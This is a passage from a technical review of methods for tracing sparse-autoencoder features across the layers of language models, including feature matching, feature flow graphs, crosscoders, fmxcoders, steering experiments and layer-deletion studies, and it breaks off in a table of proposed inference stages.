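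The result also seems to conflict with SAE Match, which did better in later layers. Seed differences could explain many of the missing matches in GPT-2, but probably not why they increase with depth, because Gerasimov and colleagues found later GPT-2 dictionaries more reproducible than early ones. The two studies being compared also used different models, dictionaries and measures of similarity. A later layer could add an existing direction at new tokens, which would lower the correlation between activations without changing the decoder direction.

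Balcells and colleagues checked whether the features that disappeared were still present at the next layer but missing from its SAE. They took the part of the next layer's activation vector that its SAE didn't reconstruct and projected it onto the old latent's decoder direction. They found no sign of the missing features and suggest that the features no longer exist at that layer, perhaps because they split or merged. But the test covers only the old direction, so it would miss a feature whose direction had changed.

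Some new latents looked like combinations of earlier ones. A latent for Estonia at layer 2 was almost never active unless two latents at layer 1 were also active, one for places in the Baltic region and one mainly for Estonian names. The researchers liken this to an AND gate, but high necessity doesn't fully establish one, because both earlier latents could be active without the later one. They also use high sufficiency to find approximate OR gates, such as two latents for different names containing "Life" that feed a general latent for "Life", though the general latent could still activate when neither of the earlier two does.

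Other latents became more specialised. One at layer 2 responded to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related latent at layer 4 responded to it only in court cases. The researchers found such cases by looking for clusters of related latents in the network of similarities. They give examples of combined and specialised latents but don't estimate how common either kind is.

Correlation doesn't show that the earlier latent causes the later one to activate. To test for causation, the researchers set the earlier latent to zero and measured the change in the later one. The average effect grew with each of the similarity measures, but the relationship was weak. Zeroing one latent can have no effect if another would have activated the later latent anyway.

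The study also supports the idea that poor descriptions hide real matches in early layers. GPT-3.5 described one latent at layer 0 as responding to padding and cushioning, and its counterpart at layer 1 as responding to objects with flat surfaces. The two latents had a correlation of 0.99, and the first actually responded to the words "pad" and "pads". A judge who saw only the descriptions would probably have called the latents different.

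### Feature flow

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, went back to comparing weights but dropped the one-to-one rule. They multiply the two decoder matrices to get the cosine similarity of every pair of latents, then keep only the k highest values for each latent and set them to 1:

T = 1 for the k most similar latents, 0 for all others

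They call T the transition operator because it converts a set of latents at one place in the model into a set at another. With k = 1, each latent matches its nearest neighbour, and several latents can share the same neighbour. In the example with French text and dates, matching backwards from the later layer would link both French latents to the original one, so the split would be visible. The old latent for dates would have no match in the later layer.

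Between layers 14 and 15 of Gemma-2-2B, nearest-neighbour matching predicted the later activation vectors better than any one-to-one pairing Laptev and colleagues tried. Folding helped scale the activations but barely changed which latents the one-to-one methods paired, unless the comparison included encoder offsets. This agrees with the expansion of the squared distance above. The original experiments included these offsets, which may be why folding helped there.

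To find where a feature comes from, the researchers compare a latent after a given layer with the latents in three other dictionaries, which cover the previous layer's residual stream, the current layer's MLP output and its attention output. If the best match is in the previous residual stream and the other two dictionaries have no close match, the feature probably carried over unchanged. A close match only in the MLP or attention output suggests that the feature is new. Close matches in both the previous residual stream and one of these outputs suggest that the layer modified an existing feature.

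Repeating this layer by layer produces a "flow graph" of a feature's history. One such graph starts from a particle physics latent at layer 24. At layer 7, the chain's latent has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP latent for datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 with its closest match in the previous residual stream. The chain ends at layer 0 with a latent whose description concerns neglect or care in families. Every latent has a nearest neighbour, however distant, so a long chain isn't evidence that one feature persisted throughout.

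Laptev and colleagues tested the matches on datasets of general web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code. For each active latent, they checked which of its matched predecessors were also active. The most common result in Gemma was that none were active, which could mean a matching error or a feature with a more complicated origin. From about layer 16, a growing share of latents had an active predecessor only in the residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer had one only in the MLP. This fits the SAE Match results for the same model and suggests that later layers create fewer new features.

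The researchers then removed the predecessors to see whether the later latents switched off. At layers 6, 12 and 18, removing the nearest match switched off the later latent much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five nearest. Some of this follows from geometry, because subtracting a predecessor whose decoder direction overlaps with the later latent's encoder direction lowers the later latent's score even if the block does nothing. When a latent had several predecessors, the researchers usually had to remove all of them to switch it off. A close match also doesn't guarantee the same effect, as Li found when comparing seeds.

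### Steering with matched latents

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activation vectors, usually by adding or removing a feature's direction. Laptev and colleagues tested whether matched latents could improve this. They first tried to stop Gemma from writing about scientific concepts after a prompt about the problems of theoretical physics. They chose ten relevant latents by hand, built flow graphs from them, and kept related latents at other layers. For each latent with activation a and decoder direction v, they changed the activation vector x to

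x + (r − 1)av

Setting r to 0 removes the latent's contribution, and a negative r steers the model in the opposite direction. GPT-4o mini scored the resulting text for topic and coherence.

Steering with latents from the flow graphs suppressed the topic better than steering with only the original ten, and its success depended less on the choice of r. Intervening at all layers up to a chosen one also worked better than intervening at a single layer. The researchers suggest that several small changes distort the activation vectors less than one large change.

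They also tried to make the model write about anger, mental health, weddings or religion, starting from one latent at layer 12 for each topic. Steering at several layers usually made the topic more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

These results show that the flow graphs can identify useful latents. They are weaker evidence that the matches track the same feature, because the researchers also selected latents by their descriptions and changed more latents than in the baseline. Adding the same number of relevant latents without using flow graphs would have been a better comparison.

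The graphs may also help explain the side effects of amplifying a latent. Earlier work found that strongly amplifying a latent for London made Gemma write about fashion shows and art exhibitions. The flow graph for this latent contained latents related to fashion in earlier layers.

### Training dictionaries to correspond

Matching can only find correspondences that separate training runs happened to produce. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, instead train each layer's latents to predict the next layer's. Leaving out the offsets, their method (S2S) works like this:

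1. Encode the activation vector at layer t: z(t) = TopK(E(t) x(t)).
2. Decode it into a prediction of the next layer's vector: x̂(t+1) = D(t) z(t).
3. Encode that prediction with the next layer's encoder: ẑ(t+1) = TopK(E(t+1) x̂(t+1)).
4. Adjust layer t's encoder and decoder to reduce |ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)|², where z(t+1) comes from the model's actual activation vector.

Training has two phases. In the first, each layer learns to predict the next activation vector itself, with 64 active latents. The second uses the four steps above with 32 active latents and trains the layers from last to first. The last layer learns to match the model's output, and this order gives each layer a finished target to predict. In GPT-2 Large, training the layers from first to last instead lowered the sentiment-steering score from 0.197 to 0.174, and skipping the first phase lowered it to 0.157.

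The researchers measure how latents at adjacent layers relate with a correspondence matrix:

M(t) = E(t+1) D(t)

The entry in row j and column i shows how much latent i's decoder direction raises or lowers latent j's score at the next layer. It leaves out the offsets and the TopK rule, so it describes a possible influence, not what happens on a particular input. For each latent, the researchers calculate how much of its column's total absolute value comes from the five entries largest in absolute value. A high share means the latent affects only a few latents at the next layer.

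They tested S2S on eight models with up to about 2 billion parameters, using five seeds and comparing it with seven other methods. Among these were a transcoder, which here predicts the next layer's activation vector, and a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the MLP outputs of its own and all later layers. An end-to-end SAE trains on the model's output as well, and the "shared encoder" has one encoder for all layers but separate decoders. The results for GPT-2 Large are typical:

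| Method | Share of five largest entries | Predictability of next layer's scores (R²) | Change in output (KL) | Effect of removing top latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | 0.207 | 0.286 | 0.095 | 0.079 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.231 | 0.313 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| TopK SAE | 0.272 | 0.335 | 0.081 | 0.112 |
| Transcoder | 0.295 | 0.361 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.327 | 0.345 | 0.049 | 0.191 |
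| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.344 | 0.397 | 0.067 | 0.161 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 0.424 | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| S2S | 0.545 | 0.600 | 0.046 | 0.229 |

S2S had the strongest correspondence in all eight models. Kaneko and colleagues caution that these scores overlap with the training objective, so they mainly confirm that training worked. The shared encoder's poor results suggest that forcing layers to use the same latents isn't enough to produce meaningful correspondences.

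The shares in the first column are also surprisingly high for every method. GPT-2 Large has a 1,280-dimensional residual stream and 20,480 latents per layer. If all the encoder directions had length 1 and unrelated latents overlapped only by chance, their entries in a column would add up to about 450. Five perfect matches would then account for only about 1% of the total. Encoder directions with very unequal lengths could raise that percentage, but the shares are hard to interpret as the number of features that a latent turns into.

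Control experiments show that a high share can be misleading in other ways. The researchers trained a direct map from one layer's latents to the next's, without passing through a predicted activation vector. Averaged over the eight models, its share was higher than that of S2S (0.766 against 0.537), but its R² was lower (0.309 against 0.587). Using the earlier activation vector itself as the prediction gave an R² of 0.323, so part of the predictability arises because the residual stream changes slowly from layer to layer.

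S2S also had more training than most of the other methods. To check whether this explained the improvement, the researchers gave a control version the same extra training on GPT-2 Large but had it keep predicting activation vectors. The control's share was 0.314 and its R² was 0.374, so most of the gain came from predicting latents. S2S left slightly more variance unexplained than the control did (14.2% compared with 13.7%). Evidently, dictionaries trained on the model's activations can correspond much better than separately trained ones do. But this doesn't mean that the model itself uses the features S2S picks out, since training selected them partly for being easy to predict.

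The researchers therefore treat the ablation and steering tests as their main independent evidence. In the ablation test, they removed the one, two, four or eight most active latents at a layer and measured how much further the output moved from the original model's output. The average effect across models was 0.216 for S2S and 0.185 for the end-to-end SAE, although the end-to-end SAE did better on Pythia-160M. On GPT-2 Large, removing the top latents in S2S had 1.52 times the effect of removing other active latents matched for activation strength, compared with 1.37 times for the end-to-end SAE.

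For steering, they adjusted the strength of each method so that all of them changed the model's output by the same overall amount. They then measured changes in sentiment and in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods. S2S did best in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and significantly better than every other method in 12.

These tests show that S2S finds latents that affect the output, but they don't check whether removing a latent switches off its supposed successor. The researchers also tested whether successors keep the same meaning. One language model described 50 latents at layer 17 of GPT-2 Large and their strongest matches at the next layer, and another rated whether each pair expressed the same concept. It rated 72% of S2S pairs as the same, compared with 48% of end-to-end SAE pairs and 2% of random pairs.

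They also followed latents through several layers. A latent for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A latent for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it. A latent for local grammar gradually lost any clear successor.

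## Crosscoders: one feature with a different direction at each layer

A multi-layer SAE can fail to track a feature whose direction changes between layers, and matching separate dictionaries depends on what each training run happened to learn. A crosscoder avoids both problems by giving each latent one activation shared by all layers but a separate direction at each layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research update that they ask readers to treat like results shown at a lab meeting.

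### One activation, many directions

The encoder reads the activation vectors from all L layers at one token and adds up the scores:

z = ReLU(E(1)x(1) + E(2)x(2) + … + E(L)x(L) + b)

Here E(l) is the encoder matrix for layer l, b is an offset, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Each layer's own decoder then reconstructs that layer from the same list of activations:

x̂(l) = D(l)z + b(l)

Training minimises the reconstruction error, summed over the layers, plus a penalty:

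loss = sum over l of |x(l) − x̂(l)|² + λ × sum over i of zᵢ(|dᵢ(1)| + |dᵢ(2)| + … + |dᵢ(L)|)

In the penalty, |dᵢ(l)| is the length, or norm, of latent i's decoder direction at layer l. It shows how much the latent contributes to that layer's reconstruction when it is active. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A crosscoder assumes the same-inputs claim and doesn't test it directly, because an active latent has the same activation for a given token at layer 5 as at layer 12. The evidence comes from how well the crosscoder reconstructs the layers under this restriction, and from the decoder directions it learns.

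Lindsey and colleagues chose a penalty that sums the norms of a latent's decoder directions across layers, partly because this makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. An alternative is to treat the directions as one long vector, whose length is the square root of the sum of the squared norms. If a latent has an activation of 1 and a norm of 1 at each of 18 layers, the sum is 18, the same as for 18 latents in separate SAEs. The square-root penalty would be only √18, or about 4.2, so a crosscoder could lower its loss just by spreading latents across layers.

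The plain sum also helps to reveal features that belong to only a few layers. If a latent has a norm of 1 at one layer, adding a norm of 0.1 at the next raises the penalty by 0.1 under the sum but only 0.005 under the square root. The sum therefore discourages small contributions unless they improve the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty. The researchers say the square-root version may be better when neither of these things matters, because it describes all the layers together more efficiently.

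### Persistence and cross-layer superposition

One motivation for crosscoders is that a feature may persist across layers. Lindsey and colleagues imagine a model that combines two features, both present at the same five consecutive layers, into a third feature present at the last three. An ideal crosscoder would need three latents to represent them, while separate SAEs would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13. Most of the causal links between those 13 latents would only show a feature causing itself at the next layer.

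The other motivation is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers jointly build one feature. Two neighbouring MLPs both read the residual stream. The later one also receives the earlier one's update, but if it makes little use of that update, the two work almost in parallel. If a model has more layers than its computation has steps, it could split one step between the two MLPs and so spread a feature across both. Templeton and colleagues suspect that models often do this. A crosscoder could represent both parts of the feature with one latent.

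When a latent's norm grows over two layers, it is hard to tell why from the norms alone. Both layers could be building the feature, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that one layer might produce it and the next simply amplify it. They suggest that settling this would require tracing the computation itself.

### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

To test whether layers share structure, the researchers trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at all 18 layers of a model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They normalised each layer's activations so that every layer contributed about equally to the loss. They also tried different dictionary sizes and training lengths to find the best combination for each compute budget.

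How a crosscoder compares with SAEs depends on whether one holds the total number of latents or the loss fixed. A crosscoder with 10,000 latents takes about as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each, which have 180,000 in total. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

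The lower loss per latent is good evidence that layers share structure. Without shared structure, each crosscoder latent would be useful at only one layer, and the crosscoder would have no advantage over SAEs with the same total number of latents. But shared structure doesn't imply that features are active on the same inputs at different layers. A latent that represents French text at layer 6 can lower the loss at layer 12 by predicting anything in layer 12's activations that tends to accompany French text.

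The crosscoder's advantage was much larger when Lindsey and colleagues compared reconstruction error with the number of active latents in the whole model. This is partly because a feature that persists through all 18 layers counts once for the crosscoder and up to 18 times for the SAEs. Matching the SAEs' latents after training could in theory remove the duplicates, but the researchers expect this to be difficult because SAE training is partly random.

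They also tried restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, hoping to get most of the benefit for less compute. The loss improved roughly in proportion to the window's size, from one layer to all 18, so no size stood out. In another variant, each latent read only one layer but reconstructed that layer and all later ones. This "weakly causal" crosscoder used compute slightly more efficiently than the full one, but needed three to four times as many latents for the same loss.

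A good total loss can also hide large differences between layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a crosscoder for 17 positions in a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Fidelity is 1 if replacing the layer's MLP output with its reconstruction leaves the model's loss unchanged, and 0 if it raises the loss as much as deleting that output. Average fidelity fell from above 0.9 at the first layer to 0.13 at the last. The crosscoder had only 1,536 latents, twice the number of dimensions in the residual stream, so a larger one might do better.

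### How strength changes with depth

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents from the 18-layer model. For most latents, the norm peaked at one layer and declined in earlier and later layers. Some norms declined suddenly, but many declined gradually and were substantial at most or even all layers.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of different sizes, then looked for groups of layers where the same latents tended to be strong. When they set the number of groups to four, one covered the early layers of all three models, one the late layers of all three, one the middle of the smallest model, and one the middle of the two larger models. Many latents therefore seem to belong to a broad region of the model, though the researchers call this analysis very preliminary.

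The penalty on decoder norms may make features look more local than they are. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 and its feature has strength c at some layer. The decoder norm d that minimises (c − d)² + λd is c − λ/2, or zero if c is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature with strengths of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 at successive layers gets decoder norms of 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The latent seems to disappear at the fourth layer, although the model still represents the feature there.

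Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found this effect in a crosscoder that compared two models instead of several layers, trained on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. Many latents had a norm near zero in the base model, so they appeared to be unique to the chat model, but most were not. For some, the penalty had shrunk the base model's direction to zero. For others, different latents represented the same concept in the base model.

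The penalty does nothing to prevent such splitting. One latent with a norm of 1 in both models adds 1 + 1 to the penalty, and so do two latents that each have a norm of 1 in one model. Minder and colleagues largely solved both problems by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. This discourages splitting, because two latents take up two places in the batch instead of one.

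The same arithmetic applies to layers, so some of the local latents in the 18-layer model may be pieces of features that persist across more layers. Checking this would be harder than it was for two models. Minder and colleagues tested whether a latent's chat direction helped explain the base model's activations, which makes sense because a base model and its chat version mostly use similar directions. Between distant layers, a latent's direction at one layer could fail to explain the activations at the other because the feature's direction has changed.

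### How directions change with depth

Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 36 latents and compared each one's decoder directions across layers. Most were much more stable than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent stayed strong. The amount of drift varied widely. One latent kept a fairly stable direction wherever it had an appreciable norm, while another persisted throughout the model but changed direction rapidly.

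This is evidence against the same-direction claim between distant layers, and suggests that the residual stream doesn't carry these features forward unchanged. Barez and colleagues cite the work as suggesting that the model represents certain features consistently across layers instead of recomputing them at each one. That is reasonable if "consistently" refers to when a feature is active, but not if it refers to the feature's direction.

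The researchers looked for a source of the drift by training a crosscoder around a single MLP. Its encoder read the residual stream before the MLP, and its decoders reconstructed both that vector and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. For latents in both, the correlation between the two decoder directions was positive on average, but it was low and varied widely. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs relay many features without changing them nonlinearly, but write them in a different direction.

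Such a relay need not erase the old direction, because an MLP adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose a feature starts as a vector of length 1 along direction v, and each of the next four MLPs adds a component of length 0.5 at right angles to v and to the earlier additions. The feature's vector then has length √(1 + 4 × 0.25) = √2, and its cosine similarity with v is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is an angle of 45 degrees. Its projection onto v is still 1, so someone could still detect the feature along v, even though its decoder direction has changed a lot.

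The added components may belong to a different feature. If a later block represents "the next word is French" on almost the same tokens as an earlier feature for French text, the crosscoder can reconstruct both with one latent. That latent's direction would then change across layers because the model had added a new feature, not because it had changed the original feature's direction. A cosine alone can't distinguish addition from replacement, but measuring how much of a latent's early direction remains in its later ones would help.

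### Norm coherence and functional coherence

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, argue that crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers. They trained ordinary crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight neighbouring layers in the middle of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. The crosscoders used BatchTopK, with an average of 64 active latents per token. The researchers defined two quantities to measure how far each latent spans the layers.

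Norm coherence uses the decoder:

norm coherence = (sum of the latent's decoder norms over all layers) / (largest of those norms)

Functional coherence uses the encoder. The researchers set one layer's input to the crosscoder to zero, leave the others alone, and record how much the latent's activation changes as a fraction of its original value. S(l) is the average of this change over many tokens when layer l is the missing one:

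functional coherence = (sum of S(l) over all layers) / (largest S(l))

Both measures run from 1, when everything depends on one layer, to the number of layers, when all contribute equally.

A latent with equal decoder norms at all eight layers has a norm coherence of 8. If its encoder gets a score of 3.0 from one layer and 0.1 from each of the other seven, its activation is 3.7. Zeroing the layer that contributes 3.0 lowers the activation to 0.7, a change of 81%. Zeroing any other layer lowers it to 3.6, a change of 2.7%. The changes add up to 100%, so functional coherence is 100/81, or about 1.2. It is much lower than norm coherence because the latent's activation depends mostly on one layer, even though the latent contributes equally to the reconstruction of all eight.

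In Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged above 7 and functional coherence about 2. Demou and colleagues take this to mean that a typical latent depends on only one or two layers. But functional coherence is an effective number of layers, so a latent with a value of 2 can depend on more than two. For example, a latent that gets a score of 7 from one layer and 1 from each of the other seven has a functional coherence of 14/7 = 2, although half its activation comes from outside the main layer.

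The even norms seem to conflict with the peaks that Lindsey and colleagues found, but differences between the two crosscoders could explain this. Demou and colleagues studied only eight neighbouring layers, and BatchTopK put no penalty on decoder norms. Their crosscoders also started with random weights of equal average size at every layer. In 1,024 dimensions, the width of Pythia-410M's residual stream, random directions like these have a norm coherence of about 7.8 before training. An average above 7 may partly show that little in training pushed the norms to become unequal. This supports the researchers' view that norms are a poor guide to whether a latent spans layers.

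### Shared factors and layer masking

Demou and colleagues blame two properties of the ordinary crosscoder. Its encoder and decoder weights for different layers are independent, and its training doesn't discourage a latent from relying on a single layer. Their alternative, the factorised masked crosscoder (fmxcoder), changes both.

The simpler of its two versions builds every direction from a shared set of R components:

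direction of latent i at layer l = sum over r of U(i, r) × V(l, r) × w(r)

Here w(r) is a direction in activation space, V(l, r) sets how strongly layer l uses it, and U(i, r) sets how strongly latent i uses it. An update to w(r) during training therefore affects many latents and layers at once. The main experiments use a more flexible factorisation called a tensor ring, which lets the pattern across layers vary more from latent to latent. The fmxcoders have about as many parameters as the ordinary crosscoders.

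The other change is layer masking, which sets each layer's input to zero with a probability of 5% during training, independently for each token. The fmxcoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens lose at least one layer (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%). A latent that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is missing, so training favours latents that read several.

The table compares these methods with per-layer SAEs. The F1 scores come from six classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a news story's topic. For each task, the researchers chose the single latent that best separated the classes. Reconstruction errors cannot be compared between models.

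| Model | Measure | SAEs | Ordinary crosscoder | Fmxcoder without masking | Fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Reconstruction error | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 small | Average F1 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | Reconstruction error | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-410M | Average F1 | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Reconstruction error | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
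| Pythia-1.4B | Average F1 | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Reconstruction error | 1.58 | 3.29 | 2.03 | 2.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Average F1 | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The ordinary crosscoders had the highest reconstruction errors everywhere and scored well below the SAEs on classification in three of the four models. The higher errors don't contradict the results from the 18-layer model. If each SAE here has as many latents as the crosscoder, the eight SAEs have eight times as many in total, and Lindsey and colleagues also found crosscoders at a disadvantage in that kind of comparison.

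The fmxcoders classified much better because of their shared factors, not because their latents depended on more layers. Without masking, functional coherence in Pythia-410M stayed at about 2, yet classification was at its best. Masking roughly doubled functional coherence but lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points. In further tests on that model, masking 10% of layer inputs instead of none raised functional coherence from about 2 to about 4 and lowered F1 by up to 14 points. Dependence on one or two layers therefore can't be the main reason the ordinary crosscoders did badly.

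Classification scores are also weak evidence of whether the model uses something as a feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work showing that combinations of features can be read even from random networks. A latent that identifies news topics well shows that the information is available, but not that later layers use it.

Demou and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to classify latents by whether their top tokens shared a meaning or only a surface pattern, such as being digits. In Gemma-2-2B, the number of latents with a shared meaning rose from 405 in the ordinary crosscoder to 3,319 in the masked fmxcoder. In GPT-2 small, it rose from 160 to 2,045. Latents with only a surface pattern also became more common in every model except Gemma. In GPT-2 small, only 19% of the ordinary crosscoder's latents fit either category, compared with 49% of the fmxcoder's.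 This suggests that the ordinary crosscoders had learned poorly in general. They might improve with different training settings, since the researchers used the same optimiser settings for every variant. The crosscoder in Kaneko and colleagues' comparison did better than ordinary SAEs.

The simpler factorisation also provides an indirect test of the one-map claim. In their smallest version for Pythia-410M, the researchers used 963 components, fewer than the residual stream's 1,024 dimensions. If those components are linearly independent and each layer uses all of them, a single matrix can carry every latent's decoder direction from one layer to another:

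M = W × diag(V(m, r) / V(l, r)) × W⁺

The columns of W are the shared directions w(r), W⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and the diagonal matrix rescales each component from its strength at layer l to its strength at layer m. The one-map claim therefore holds for all 16,384 latents by construction. Reconstruction error was about 40% higher than with 7,707 components, but roughly the same as the ordinary crosscoder's.

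So a dictionary in which all directions change together can describe these eight layers moderately well. Some of the extra error must come from having an eighth as many parameters, so the restriction to one map may itself add less than 40% to the error. However, massive activations can make reconstruction error a poor guide to most features. The ordinary crosscoder for this model explained 98.6% of the variance, but its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.87 with the original vectors. The eight layers are also neighbours, so the result doesn't show whether one map would work from layer 2 to layer 20.

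Demou and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They used one dictionary size and one sparsity level for the main results, and trained each variant only once on each model. Chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain gaps of 13 to 18 points in three models, but they make smaller differences uncertain. The largest model has about 2 billion parameters, and eight layers is far fewer than a frontier model has.

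### What zeroing a layer measures

The 18-layer crosscoder's latents evidently helped to reconstruct several layers, since it had a lower loss than SAEs with the same total number of latents and its decoder directions were more stable than chance. These results suggest that Demou and colleagues are not entirely right that an ordinary crosscoder finds no global features and only places layer-local ones in a common coordinate system. The low functional coherence concerns which layers the encoder reads, not which layers the latents help to reconstruct.

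An encoder can ignore a layer that contains the feature. Suppose the model writes a feature at layer 9 and carries it unchanged to layer 16. The encoder could read it from any of these eight layers and get the same value. If it reads only layer 9, functional coherence is 1, although the feature is present in all eight. In the weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads a single layer by design, so its functional coherence is always 1. Lindsey and colleagues still found this design promising for tracing how features affect one another.

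A low value is therefore weak evidence against persistence. It is better evidence against cross-layer superposition, because a latent that combines fragments from several layers should change when one of them is missing. But Demou and colleagues collected their activations from the residual stream, where the encoder can read the whole feature from a single layer once all the fragments are present. Training a crosscoder on the outputs of individual MLPs would give a clearer test.

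High functional coherence is ambiguous too. Masking trains the encoder to read the same information from several layers in case one is missing. This can raise functional coherence even when the model has only carried a feature forward, rather than built it over several layers.

Zero is also an unnatural replacement for an activation vector. A layer might add 2.0 to a latent's score on every token, with an offset of −2.0 cancelling it. This constant contribution doesn't help detect the feature, but zeroing the layer's vector lowers the score by 2.0 and makes the latent appear to depend on that layer. Replacing the vector with the layer's average would avoid this by keeping the constant contribution.

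The formula can also give too much weight to tokens on which the latent was originally inactive. It divides the change in activation by the original activation plus 0.00000001, which avoids division by zero. If zeroing a layer raises an activation from 0 to 0.5, the relative change is therefore 50 million. Averaged over the 10 million tokens that Demou and colleagues used, this one token would add 5 to S(l), whereas all the tokens on which zeroing reduced the activation could add at most 1 in total. A few such tokens could make one layer dominate the result. Averaging only over tokens on which the latent was originally active would prevent this.

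Researchers could test the same-inputs claim more directly by fitting a separate linear predictor of the latent's activation at each layer and testing it on new tokens. If layers 9 and 16 both predicted the activation well, the information would be present at both, whichever one the crosscoder's encoder read. If only layer 9 did, the latent would be local to layer 9, even if its decoder norm at layer 16 were large.

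## Whether a feature does the same work at another depth

Even if layers 9 and 16 hold the same information, the same-effect claim requires the model to use it in the same way at both layers. A change at layer 9 passes through seven blocks before it reaches layer 16, and any of them may act on it.

### Why the remaining layers matter

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector v to the activation vector, once at layer 5 and once at layer 30. Let the matrix K describe what the blocks between those two layers do to a small push, and the matrix R what the blocks after layer 30 do to it. The final activation vector then changes by roughly

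RKv for the push at layer 5

Rv for the push at layer 30

(K and R are matrices of derivatives, like those behind the Jacobian lens, but for a single input. They cover all its token positions, because attention can copy a push from one position to another.)

A push along v has the same effect at layer 5 as at layer 30 only if R(Kv − v) = 0, which means the blocks in between either leave v unchanged or change it in ways that make no difference later. If the feature has a different direction w at layer 30, the condition becomes R(Kv − w) = 0, so a push along v at layer 5 must arrive at layer 30 as w or as something with the same later effects.

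For example, let (1, 0) be the direction for French text and (0, 1) the direction for "the next word is French". A block at layer 12 reads the first direction and adds 0.8 times as much of the second, and the unembedding uses only the second. Adding (1, 0) at layer 5 therefore results in (1, 0.8) after layer 12, which makes French words more likely. Adding it at layer 30 doesn't change the prediction, because layer 12 has already run and the vector stays (1, 0). Yet SAEs at both layers could have a latent along (1, 0) that activates on the same tokens.

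Similar activity can also mislead people about what a latent does. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. Some latents activate on a pair of final digits, such as 6 and 9, and feed into latents for sums that end in 5. When the researchers looked only at example texts, they mistook a "6 plus 9" latent for a "sum ends in 5" latent. They suspect that the problem is worse in ordinary language, where a label such as "harmful request" may cover latents with different roles at different depths.

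### Deleting and swapping layers

If neighbouring layers did similar work in a shared format, their order shouldn't matter much. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted one layer at a time and, in a separate test, swapped one pair of neighbouring layers at a time. They then compared each altered model's predictions with the original's on a million tokens of text.

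The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust. That range apparently excludes changes to the first layer, since deleting it or swapping it with the second ruined the predictions, spreading probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did the same in Pythia, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, so without it later layers receive unfamiliar input.

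In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. Writing f and g for two neighbouring blocks and x for their input shows why this might be:

normal order: x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

swapped: x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

f deleted: x + g(x)

If neither block responds to what the other has just added, swapping them changes nothing, whereas deleting f still removes f(x). In a swap, as in a deletion, block g receives its input one layer too early, but the swap also tests f on input that arrives one layer too late. Middle blocks seem to work reasonably well with both early and late inputs, which supports the idea of a shared format.

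However, the swap would also be harmless if the two blocks did unrelated work. If layer 12 handles grammar and layer 13 handles names, neither needs the other's update, whatever format each uses. The architecture also matters. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work in which image networks with residual connections still worked after a layer was removed, while those without them did not. They see this as strong evidence that adjacent layers have similar representations. But a residual connection also limits the damage more directly, because deleting a block removes only its own update and leaves everything else in the stream.

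Swapping layers, like deleting them, gives little evidence about layers further apart. The predictions that changed, which account for up to 28% of the accuracy, might also be the ones that depend on the features a researcher cares about.

### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements, some of them also on Microsoft's Phi models, and proposed that language models process text in four stages.

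| Stage | Location | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates more on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Build features from context | The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
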